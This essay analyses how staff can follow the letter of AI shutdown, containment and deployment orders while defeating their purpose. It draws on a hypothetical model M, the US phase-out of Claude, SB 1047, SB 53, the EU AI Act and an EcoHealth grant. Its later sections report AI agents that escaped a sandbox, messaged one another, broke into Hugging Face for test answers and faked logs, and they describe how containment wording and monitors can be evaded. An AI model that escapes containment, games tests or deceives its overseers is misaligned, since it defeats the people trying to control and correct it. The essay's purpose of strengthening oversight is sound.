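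Adults use loopholes as well. A 2025 paper from the same line of research, also called *Loopholes*, found that people use them most often with equals and superiors. Participants expected others to use a loophole when the two sides wanted different things and refusing would have bad consequences. Both conditions hold for most employees who dislike an order.

However, using a loophole does not always get someone in less trouble than refusing. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults short stories about other adults, some of whom were dealing with a boss. In one story, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce his basketball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. In another, a friend tells Finn to put back a package he has stolen from a porch. Finn puts it back and takes a different one.

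Participants rated how much trouble each character would get into, from 0 to 10. In harmless stories like Omar's, they rated a loophole about 1.1 points lower than refusal. In stories about moral wrongs like Finn's, the difference was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers asked 150 other people to pick the worse of the two responses. Most still picked refusal, but the estimated share picking the loophole rose from about 15% in the harmless stories to 32% in the moral ones, based on the researchers' regression. A longer version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment with 453 people, in which moral stakes also changed how much blame and offense a loophole attracted compared with refusal.

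Moving M to the research cluster looks like Omar's basketball to someone who sees the order as housekeeping, but more like Finn's second package to someone thinking about the misused passwords. If offices work the same way, a head of safety who spells out the harm makes using the loophole nearly as risky for staff as refusing. That is far from certain, because participants were predicting how a character in a story would react, and the researchers themselves decided which stories counted as moral.

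### Departures that nobody planned

People often break rules without facing a distinct moment of choice like the one in these experiments. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, distinguished violations, which are deliberate but usually not meant to cause harm, from slips and mistakes. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he described routine violations, which are shortcuts that have become habits because the official method is clumsy and nobody objects. Optimizing violations serve a personal aim, such as relieving boredom. Necessary violations occur when people can't do the job with the time and tools they have without breaking the rule. Punishing staff for necessary violations does little good, since the next person will face the same constraints.

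Reason was writing about people who break the words of a rule, but the same pressures can also produce creative compliers, who keep to the words. If the account manager has no legitimate way to meet his Monday deadline, he may leave M running on a production server or look for a server the order doesn't mention.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how a whole organization can gradually come to accept greater risk. She studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas burned through the seals in a booster joint. The designers had not expected gas to damage the seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analyzed it and decided that enough safety margin remained, and flights continued. They reached the same conclusion when later flights came back with worse damage, so each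 accepted result became the standard for judging the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launches, but the project manager regularly waived it, as the procedures allowed. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

The order about M could drift in the same way. After the shutdown, investigators start M for ten minutes to reproduce a fault. A week later they need an hour, and they use a real customer's job because the test jobs don't trigger the problem. Within a month M is doing several customer jobs a night, and the team lists them all on its calendar as "diagnostics".

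For the first few weeks, nobody intends to defeat the order or sees that they are doing so. It becomes creative compliance only when someone realizes that the diagnostics have turned back into a service and schedules the next night anyway. The team lead who remembers the original ten-minute test may reach that point while a new colleague, who has never known M to work any other way, still hasn't noticed the change.

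One way to find out whether the team has noticed the problem is to ask what M did last night. If they would willingly tell the head of safety that it completed nine customer jobs, they probably haven't, but if they would only call it diagnostics, they probably have. The test fails with people who have persuaded themselves that the narrow reading is right, so it is safer to ask someone who gains nothing from the answer. Spiekermann reports a bargaining experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which players could offer to settle a split by a coin toss that favored them. Of the players making offers, 81% thought the toss was fair, and on average they guessed that 76% of the players on the other side would agree, but only 51% did.

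### When the person on the spot knows better

The 2025 paper *Loopholes* retells a story from the Russian revolution of 1917 that makes a strong case for silently reading an order narrowly. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march by several thousand mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as instructed, then sat still while the marchers ducked under the horses. A similar standoff twelve years earlier had ended in bloodshed. Open refusal would have been dangerous for the soldiers, and few people today would wish they had served their officers' purpose.

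An engineer at an AI company could have a good reason to read a directive narrowly too. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses M to check prescriptions overnight, and she knows that the hospital removed its old checking software last month. The head of safety doesn't know this and is on a plane. At 17:30 on Friday she notices that company records list the hospital's server as a "partner pilot", decides that a pilot isn't production, and leaves the server on. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that people on the spot have knowledge that no central planner can gather, and what she knows about the hospital is an example. Nobody writing the directive on Wednesday could have allowed for it, and patients might be hurt if she ignored it.

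This is a strong argument for leaving M on at the hospital for one night, but a poor one for not telling the head of safety. If she is right about what the head of safety would want, leaving M on doesn't defeat the order's purpose. But she knows about the hospital, while the head of safety knows what M has done at other customers, including the time it carried on after being told to stop. Neither can judge the risk properly without the other's facts. A message saying that M will stay on at the hospital until morning, and why, takes a minute to write. Without it, the head of safety may land, assume M is off everywhere, and tell customers so.

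Objecting openly has drawbacks that a silent narrow reading avoids. The engineer may irritate her boss or be overruled, and she needs someone to take the objection to. Objecting can also become a way of stalling if M keeps running while people argue. With a shutdown order, it usually makes sense to stop the system first and argue afterwards, unless stopping it would hurt someone. The silent narrow reading is easiest to defend when, as with the Cossacks, the order's aim is bad and speaking up is dangerous or pointless. AI staff are rarely in that position, but a company that punishes people for objecting pushes them closer to it.

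## Shutdown orders and the question of what counts as off

The head of safety wrote only, "Shut down model M in production by 18:00 on Friday," so the engineer could tell herself that the hospital's server was a pilot and not part of production. Almost every part of that order can be read in a way that leaves M running somewhere. Lawmakers in California and Europe have had more time to define what it means to stop an AI system, while US officials in 2026 had to work it out from a social media post.

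### The order about M, word by word

"Model M" could mean the version that customers use today, every copy of that version, or everything descended from it. Developers often make descendants by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on one kind of work. Suppose the company fine-tuned M last spring to produce "M Support", which handles billing questions for a telephone company. The team that runs M Support can point out that the order mentions only M, and that M Support has its own name and price list, so M Support stays on. Yet it inherited most of what M learned, perhaps including whatever made M use passwords without authorization. The head of safety wanted to stop a kind of behavior, and product names don't reliably identify the systems that share it.

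"Shut down" could mean that M stops serving customers, that the company also stops training it, or that someone deletes it. The account manager would prefer it to mean that M accepts no new jobs but finishes its current ones. Operators often close a service this way so that nobody loses work in progress, and an engineer could fairly call it an orderly shutdown. But M's jobs can last for days. The job for the account manager's customer would run until Monday with the customer's files and tools, and M's conduct in the middle of jobs had alarmed the head of safety.

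Deleting M would go too far, because the investigators need something to examine. Its weights, the numbers produced by training that M needs to run, do no harm in storage. But if the head of safety had been worried about theft, an intact copy in storage would be the problem. Staff can only tell what "shut down" means from the reason for the order.

The account manager has already taken advantage of the words "in production" by moving his job to the research cluster. The company's programmers could do something similar without moving anything, since many engineers use "production" to mean what customers touch, and the programmers could describe their copy of M as a development tool. If that copy stays on, M keeps its access to the company's own code and passwords, which is probably the first access that an agent that misuses passwords should lose.

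"By 18:00 on Friday" sets when M has to stop but not how long it has to stay off. The engineer could switch M off at 17:55 and start bringing it back at 18:05. A cold restart takes most of a weekend, so customers would have M again on Monday morning, before the investigators had any answers. If the head of safety writes from Frankfurt and the engineer works in San Francisco, the engineer could also keep M running for another nine hours by reading 18:00 as her own local time.

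The order states no exceptions, but staff can still find them elsewhere. The company's standard contract might promise customers thirty days' notice before the company withdraws a service. The account manager could argue that a manager's message can't cancel a contract, so the order must take effect only after the notice period ends. If every customer has that contract, M runs for another month, and customers stay exposed to a system that has already ignored one of them.

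The order also doesn't say who must carry it out. Suppose a cloud company sells access to M from its own data center, under a deal managed by the sales department. The engineer stops the machines her team runs and leaves the cloud company's copy to sales. The sales staff assume that shutting down models is engineering's job. M stays available through the cloud company, while the head of safety, who wanted it stopped everywhere, believes that it has been. An order addressed to nobody lets each reader leave the matter to someone else, as in the two-dictator version of the moral wiggle room game.

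Anyone who knew why M had to stop would struggle to justify restarting it ten minutes later. The reading that leaves M Support running is much easier to defend, because engineers could honestly disagree about whether fine-tuning had removed the fault. The head of safety may therefore face both evasion and real doubt from people who all say they were following the order.

### "Full shutdown" in California's SB 1047

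The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains a serious attempt to define "off". It would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a very expensive model. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things:

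- the training of a covered model
- a covered model that the developer controls
- all derivatives of covered models that the developer controls

Until 2027, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

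A definition like this would have settled several arguments about M. Under it, the developer has to stop training as well as service, and every copy the developer runs counts, including any on the research cluster and the programmers' copy.

M Support is a less certain case because the bill's definition of a derivative was ambiguous about cost. The bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The drafters presumably meant to include every copy that had too little fine-tuning to count as a new covered model. But the phrase could also mean that the fine-tuning itself must have cost more than $10 million, and most fine-tuning costs far less. If M Support cost $50,000 to make, its team could argue that it was not a derivative. A judge might well have rejected that argument, since M Support contains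 all the expensive training that went into M, and customers probably receive it combined with other software. Still, the drafters had set out to list everything that must stop, and their wording left it open to dispute whether the list included one of the most common kinds of copy.

"Cessation of operation" does not include deletion, and the definition sets no minimum time for a model to stay off. The bill also left each developer to describe the conditions for a full shutdown in its own safety protocol. The developer had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible, as the hospital pharmacy that depends on M shows, but the bill didn't specify how much weight to give this risk. A developer whose model processed payments for banks could therefore have cited it as a reason to keep the model running. Another provision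 lifted the developer's duties for a product to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract.

The biggest limit on the shutdown duty was that it covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the bill did not define "control". This limit had a good reason. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot stop strangers from running copies, so a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing. The provision became known as a "kill switch" requirement, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argued that opponents had misrepresented its scope.

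But a developer can also give control away. Suppose the account manager licenses a copy of M's weights to his largest customer on Thursday. On Friday the company stops everything it controls, which fits the definition, but M keeps running in the customer's data center. If the company granted the license to keep M running, it has complied creatively. A company that published M's weights two years earlier simply has no way to stop the remaining copies. The two cases would look much the same on Friday evening, so an investigator would have to ask when and why the copy left the company. A separate clause dealt with affiliated companies that arrange their structure to avoid liability, but it would not cover an independent customer.

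The bill would have partly made up for this by requiring operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. But the duty would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a finished model can take much less.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but doesn't specify everything that must shut down with them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after this summer's amendments. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to understand it, override it, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a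 safe state". The duties apply from December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2028 for systems in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

"A safe state" is a better target than "off" for many machines. A surgical robot that loses power in the middle of a cut has stopped, but it isn't in a safe state. For M, a safe state might mean completing the payment it is making and then doing nothing more. But the provider largely decides what the safe state is when it designs the button. If it decides that M should finish its current job first, an overseer who presses "stop" on Friday may have to wait until Monday for M to stop. The article also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets a provider argue for a weaker button.

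Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop the system, but the duties to stop one are elsewhere in the act and are worded differently. A deployer, meaning an organization that uses a system, must "suspend the use" of it if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create certain risks. A provider that thinks its system breaks the act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". In product law, withdrawal ends further supply, while a recall covers products that customers already have. A provider that wants to keep its customers will prefer to fix the system, and may be right to, but customers could keep using it in the meantime.

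The act is stricter when police use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material to find a suspect. If a judge or other authority refuses permission, the police must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule leaves little doubt about what they must do and when, but it covers only a single search, and they keep the system for later ones.

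### How the US government stopped using Claude

The order to remove Claude arose from a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Donald Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The same post allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Officials elsewhere had to decide whether their agency was "like" the Pentagon and therefore had the extra six months.

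That same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal designation came on March 3. It barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not think the action was legally sound and would challenge it in court.

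Removal started slowly. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two days later Reuters reported that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Others were complying. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this" and that staff were now doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel told the defense publication Janes that the Corps would not be using Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

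In late March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily halted the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. On August 27, six months after Trump's post, she struck down the designation, a ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and several agencies' measures against the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the military free to change suppliers. So the Pentagon could still order its own staff to stop using Claude, but could not punish Anthropic in these ways for refusing its terms.

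The six months from the March designation ended on September 3. That day Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic. A week later the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that Michael considered the designation still in force because the Pentagon had also made it under a second law that Lin's court could not review.

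On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in that second case by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 11 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Palantir had an interest in making the change sound smooth, but the statement fits Michael's timetable.

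### Delay, difficulty or creative compliance

The phase-out allowed Pentagon staff to keep using Claude while it was being replaced, so most of what they did with it that spring was not creative compliance. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild them around another model. New systems also needed certification before anyone could use them on military networks.

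The slow-rolling staff are harder to classify. A Pentagon technologist said that they were still using Claude to create workflows, or chains of automated tasks. The wording permitted this, since in March they had more than five months left, but each new workflow was one more thing the Pentagon would have to replace. If some staff kept building them to make the deadline unworkable, they were complying creatively. The reporting doesn't show that, and they may just have had work to finish.

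The chief information officer comes closest to honoring the letter of the order while defeating its purpose, having planned to use the permitted time in the hope of never having to comply. But the officer was betting that the government would settle, and if the issuer withdraws an order, it no longer has a purpose to defeat. The story also doesn't name the agency, which matters because if the six-month allowance didn't cover it, the order required it to stop at once, and delaying was plain disobedience.

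In September, a US official told Vincent about paying for Claude personally and doing in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. An order to agencies doesn't obviously cover a private subscription. If the official was doing government work at home, the home computer played the same role as the research cluster in the order about M. But the official didn't say that any government work went through Claude, and may have been comparing tools.

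Two facts about the order limit what anyone can conclude from this episode. First, its legal force was in dispute almost from the start, so after March an official could honestly have doubted how much of it still applied. Second, M had misbehaved, but the order did not rest on a finding that Claude had. The appeals court did accept a security argument, that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. But that argument concerned Anthropic's restrictions, which Lin had found Anthropic could not technically enforce once the military had deployed Claude. Staff who regarded the order as political had less reason to hurry than staff who thought the model was dangerous, so their reluctance may overstate the resistance that a safety order would meet. However, Pentagon staff may also fear for their careers more than software engineers do, which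 would make them resist less.

### Stopping a system that people depend on

The Claude case is better evidence of dependence on an AI system than of evasion of a shutdown order. The president demanded an immediate stop but, in the same post, allowed the heaviest users six months. If investigators had found something dangerous in Claude, it would have kept running in military operations with permission, without anyone needing a loophole. The ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" would not have solved this, because the hard part was finding another way to do the Pentagon's work.

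The person giving the order may also struggle to know how long a replacement should take. In March Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. By September, a little over six months after the order, about 90% of the work had moved, and Maven had been off Claude for months. Saunders may have been right about the normal procedure, since the Pentagon hurried this one. Still, the people who know how long a replacement takes would often rather not make it, so a head of safety who is told it will take a year can't easily tell how much of that estimate comes from reluctance rather than certification.

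Some of a system's output can also remain in use after the system is shut down. Pentagon staff had used Claude Code widely to write software, which can keep running after every copy of Claude is gone. The president's phrase "all use of Anthropic's technology" doesn't settle whether running that software counts as use. The researcher has the same question about M. By Friday she will have most of two weeks' training data from it. She could turn M off on time and still train its successor on the output of a model that nobody yet understands.

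Michael concluded from the episode that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. According to Sankar, the department now uses models from several companies, and people who build applications choose among them. That should make the next order to drop a model easier to obey. If M's developer had kept a second model ready for the hospital pharmacy, the engineer could have switched the pharmacy over on Friday afternoon, with no reason to wonder whether a pilot counts as production.

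## Containment orders and the question of what counts as inside

While M is switched off, investigators can't find out why it misused passwords. So on Monday the head of safety sends a second message: "The investigation team may run M in the sandbox, with no internet access except as testing requires. If M tries to get out, stop the run and tell me."

### What the order has to fix

In practice, "the sandbox" is whatever machines the engineer's team has put on a list. The researcher still wants training data from M, so she could ask the engineer to add her research cluster to that list. M would then count as running "in the sandbox" while staying on the same machines as before. The head of safety could prevent this by specifying which machines count and naming the one person who may add others.

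People can also carry work across a boundary drawn around machines. Suppose M finishes a customer's report inside the sandbox, and the account manager emails it to the customer. That may be fine if the head of safety was worried only about stolen passwords, since M has touched nothing outside the sandbox. But if the worry was M's judgment in general, the customer is now relying on a system that nobody understands yet.

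A model with "no internet access" usually still has some connections, because a model that writes software needs to install other people's software. Companies often handle this with an internal service that fetches approved packages from the internet. An engineer can then truthfully report that M has no internet access, because only the service connects to the internet. The head of safety would learn much more from a list of every permitted connection and what it leads to.

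The order limits access to "the investigation team", which a manager can enlarge, perhaps by adding the account manager as customer liaison. Orders that name people also tend to omit software. An investigator could have another AI agent question M and summarize the answers, and that agent may have its own passwords and internet connection. The order also leaves open whether copies of M may communicate with each other.

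The exception for testing is the widest loophole, since staff can call almost anything they do with an unreleased model a test. The account manager could describe his customer's next job as a realistic test, with some justification. At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, according to the CalMatters transcript, Anthropic's witness said the company wants its tests to be realistic because Claude has internet access when customers use it. One of the examples was searching for flaws in the Firefox browser's code, which requires fetching that code first.

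Finally, staff must judge whether the event that requires them to stop and report has happened. An engineer who sees M request a blocked address forty times could decide that M was "trying to get out", or that a badly written program was retrying a failed download. If stopping would mean losing a night's work, she will prefer the second explanation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a trigger that doesn't wait for an engineer's decision. A classifier, a program that sorts events into categories, watches for models that "aggressively probe or escape a testing environment" or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The engineer can't rationalize away an automatic stop, but someone still had to decide how much probing is aggressive. A team that knows about an open connection could also argue that a model's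 use of it wasn't unexpected.

The wording of an order to report can matter as much as the wording of an order to stop. Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests for sandbox escapes, where a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should be walled off from, and for misconfigurations, where staff set up the sandbox incorrectly. Among tests run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models using various misconfigurations, none of which compromised outside systems. Anthropic published both findings, but a less forthcoming team ordered to report "escapes" could have left out the misconfigurations.

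### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. The company responded by cutting "live web access for internal evaluations" (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic has gamed this order. The quoted phrase is a journalist's summary, and the staff carrying out the order presumably received longer instructions. But anyone drafting a containment order might write the same words, and three of them would cause problems.

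"Live" presumably separates the real web from a stored copy. A copy saved last month is clearly not live, and a model can't send a form to a real police department through it. A copy that updates every hour is harder to classify, as is a service that fetches a page only when a model requests it and then keeps the result. If the purpose is to stop Claude from acting on real websites, whether anything the model sends can reach them matters much more than the age of the page.

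"Internal" could refer to who runs a test, where it runs or whose model it is. Anthropic's witness told the Assembly that the company searched about 140,000 logs of similar tests after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the outside company running the test had left a connection open. A team that wanted to continue testing on the real web could call a contractor's test external, and the order would then not cover the arrangement that led to these incidents.

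An order that covers only "evaluations" leaves out ordinary work. Southern reports that Claude's misconduct occurred in tests and in internal use, and an employee who asks Claude to fill in a web form isn't evaluating anything. Training isn't evaluation either, as engineers use the words. There may be good reasons to exempt both, since a company whose staff work through Claude all day can't easily cut it off from the web. But a narrower order gives teams more reason to describe their projects as something other than evaluations.

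### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The July incident at OpenAI involved nearly every term of a containment order, and there is no sign that staff read any of them in bad faith. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" whose only permitted network connection let models install software packages through an internal service. Staff had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The exception for testing therefore removed a safeguard in the tests where a model was most likely to probe the boundary.

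OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble began in training, well before the tests that led to the attack. In May and June, agents used the package service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither for many of those runs. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity took the service down, and the next day the security team opened an incident. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

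By July 8 the agents had regained access. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on July 19, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed it on July 21.

OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company therefore had some of the relevant information for about six weeks before the attack, but the people who had it weren't running the response. An order that tells staff to report an escape when they "discover" one must specify whose knowledge counts as discovery.

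### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 contains such an order. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognizes four kinds of incident:

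- **Weights:** unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- **Catastrophe:** harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

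The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it falls outside the categories for weights and loss of control, even though "loss of control" describes it well in ordinary English. The catastrophe category requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the known harm was far below that. The remaining category is deception. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), examined its elements within weeks of the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain.

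They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every means available, and at that point no public evidence showed whether they had hidden their actions. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, and Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

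KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task. Their reading fits the text better. Under KQED's reading, a developer could treat any misconduct as unreportable if it happened during a test of something else.

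Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury. A regulator could answer that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". That argument has some merit, but the regulator would still have to connect the theft of test answers to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

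At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. METR and Redwood had not yet published their evidence of faked logs when Snow testified, so he didn't have it. OpenAI's witness at the hearing declined to classify the incident until the company had finished investigating.

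The 15-day deadline would also have been awkward, because the due date depends on when the count starts. OpenAI had until August 4 if it started on July 20. If it started when the team noticed the internet access in late May, a report on that activity would have been due in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. But the activity would have been even less likely to qualify for reporting then, since it had done no harm. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole design because a developer has to establish deception and increased risk before it owes the state a report, even though the report is meant to help the state establish those things.

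### A gap that legislators left

Legislators knowingly left this gap, which OpenAI did not create. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, but its supporters accepted changes to address opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists those changes, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. Yet the act's findings still describe reporting as a way to warn the government about capabilities that "may pose a threat". That purpose includes near misses, which most of the definition does not cover.

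A developer that stays silent about an incident below the threshold is therefore not complying creatively, because it did nothing to keep the incident below it. OpenAI also made the attack public, which the law didn't require. A manager could exploit the gap, for example, by rewriting the test plan after an embarrassing run so that the test appears to have been designed to elicit deception all along. Nobody has alleged this, and the dates on the documents would help an investigator check for it.

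Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn. OpenAI has since asked for the law to cover models in training and evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company would define serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover what the agents did in May, when they had reached the internet but, according to OpenAI's timeline, had not yet broken into anyone else's systems.

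### The stop condition in EcoHealth Alliance's grant

Biologists have already argued over a stopping rule that relied on the supervised party's own measurements. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the work combined parts of different viruses, and in 2016 NIH asked whether that work fell under a government pause on funding research that might make certain viruses more dangerous.

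EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that it did not, and proposed a safeguard that NIH made a condition of the grant. If a modified virus grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent, the researchers had to stop experiments with it and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The Intercept published the correspondence in 2021 and pointed out that the grantee had helped write its own limit.

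The Wuhan researchers then infected mice that carried a human receptor. In the first days, the lungs of mice given modified viruses held far more viral genetic material than those of mice given the parent virus, up to 10,000 times as much according to The Intercept. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress that mice given one modified virus had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away even though its grant required it to. He added that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

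EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 annual report, and that NIH had raised no objection and released the next year's money. It also disputed that the result had crossed the line. The researchers had counted copies of genetic material, which is not the same as measuring the growth of infectious virus, and the difference in counts had faded by the end of the experiment.

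The condition specified a number but not how or on which day to measure it, so a competent scientist could defend EcoHealth's reading of "growth". Its argument about the annual report is weaker, because a condition requiring work to stop is meant to take effect at once, and EcoHealth could easily have emailed to ask whether the result counted. NIH shares the blame, since the health department's inspector general found in 2023 that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. None of this proves that EcoHealth chose its reading in order to continue the work, which creative compliance would require.

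NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks, but the Wuhan institute never handed them over. The health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024 and, in January 2025, barred the organization and Daszak from receiving any for five years. By then the mouse experiment was more than six years old, and outsiders still couldn't check it.

The head of safety could make a similar mistake by telling the investigation team to stop if M makes more than ten attempts to leave the sandbox. The team would decide whether forty retries of one download count as forty attempts or one, and it would keep the only record. It would help to define an attempt in advance and to send a live copy of the logs to someone who doesn't need the run to continue.

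That should be easier with software than with mice, because logs are easy to copy. But a company can still choose which logs outsiders see. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood an 18-day window, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so they could not determine what the team that noticed the agents in May should have done.

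## Deployment conditions and the question of when they apply

The investigators find the fault in M, and the company wants to sell a repaired version. The head of safety sends a third message: "If the new M can work for long periods without a person directing it, put the safeguards in our policy in place before release."

Staff can avoid the safeguards by arguing that the order doesn't apply yet. The account manager could argue that M never really works alone, because customers check on it now and then. The company also has two safety policies, a long one and a shorter one that its lawyers wrote, and he could follow whichever requires less. Or he could give the new M to his largest customer on Monday and call it a preview instead of a release. AI developers and their critics have had versions of all these arguments over real products.

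### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that carries out long programming jobs. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had never given before. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution. It had no proof that the model was that capable, but it couldn't rule this out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks.

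OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

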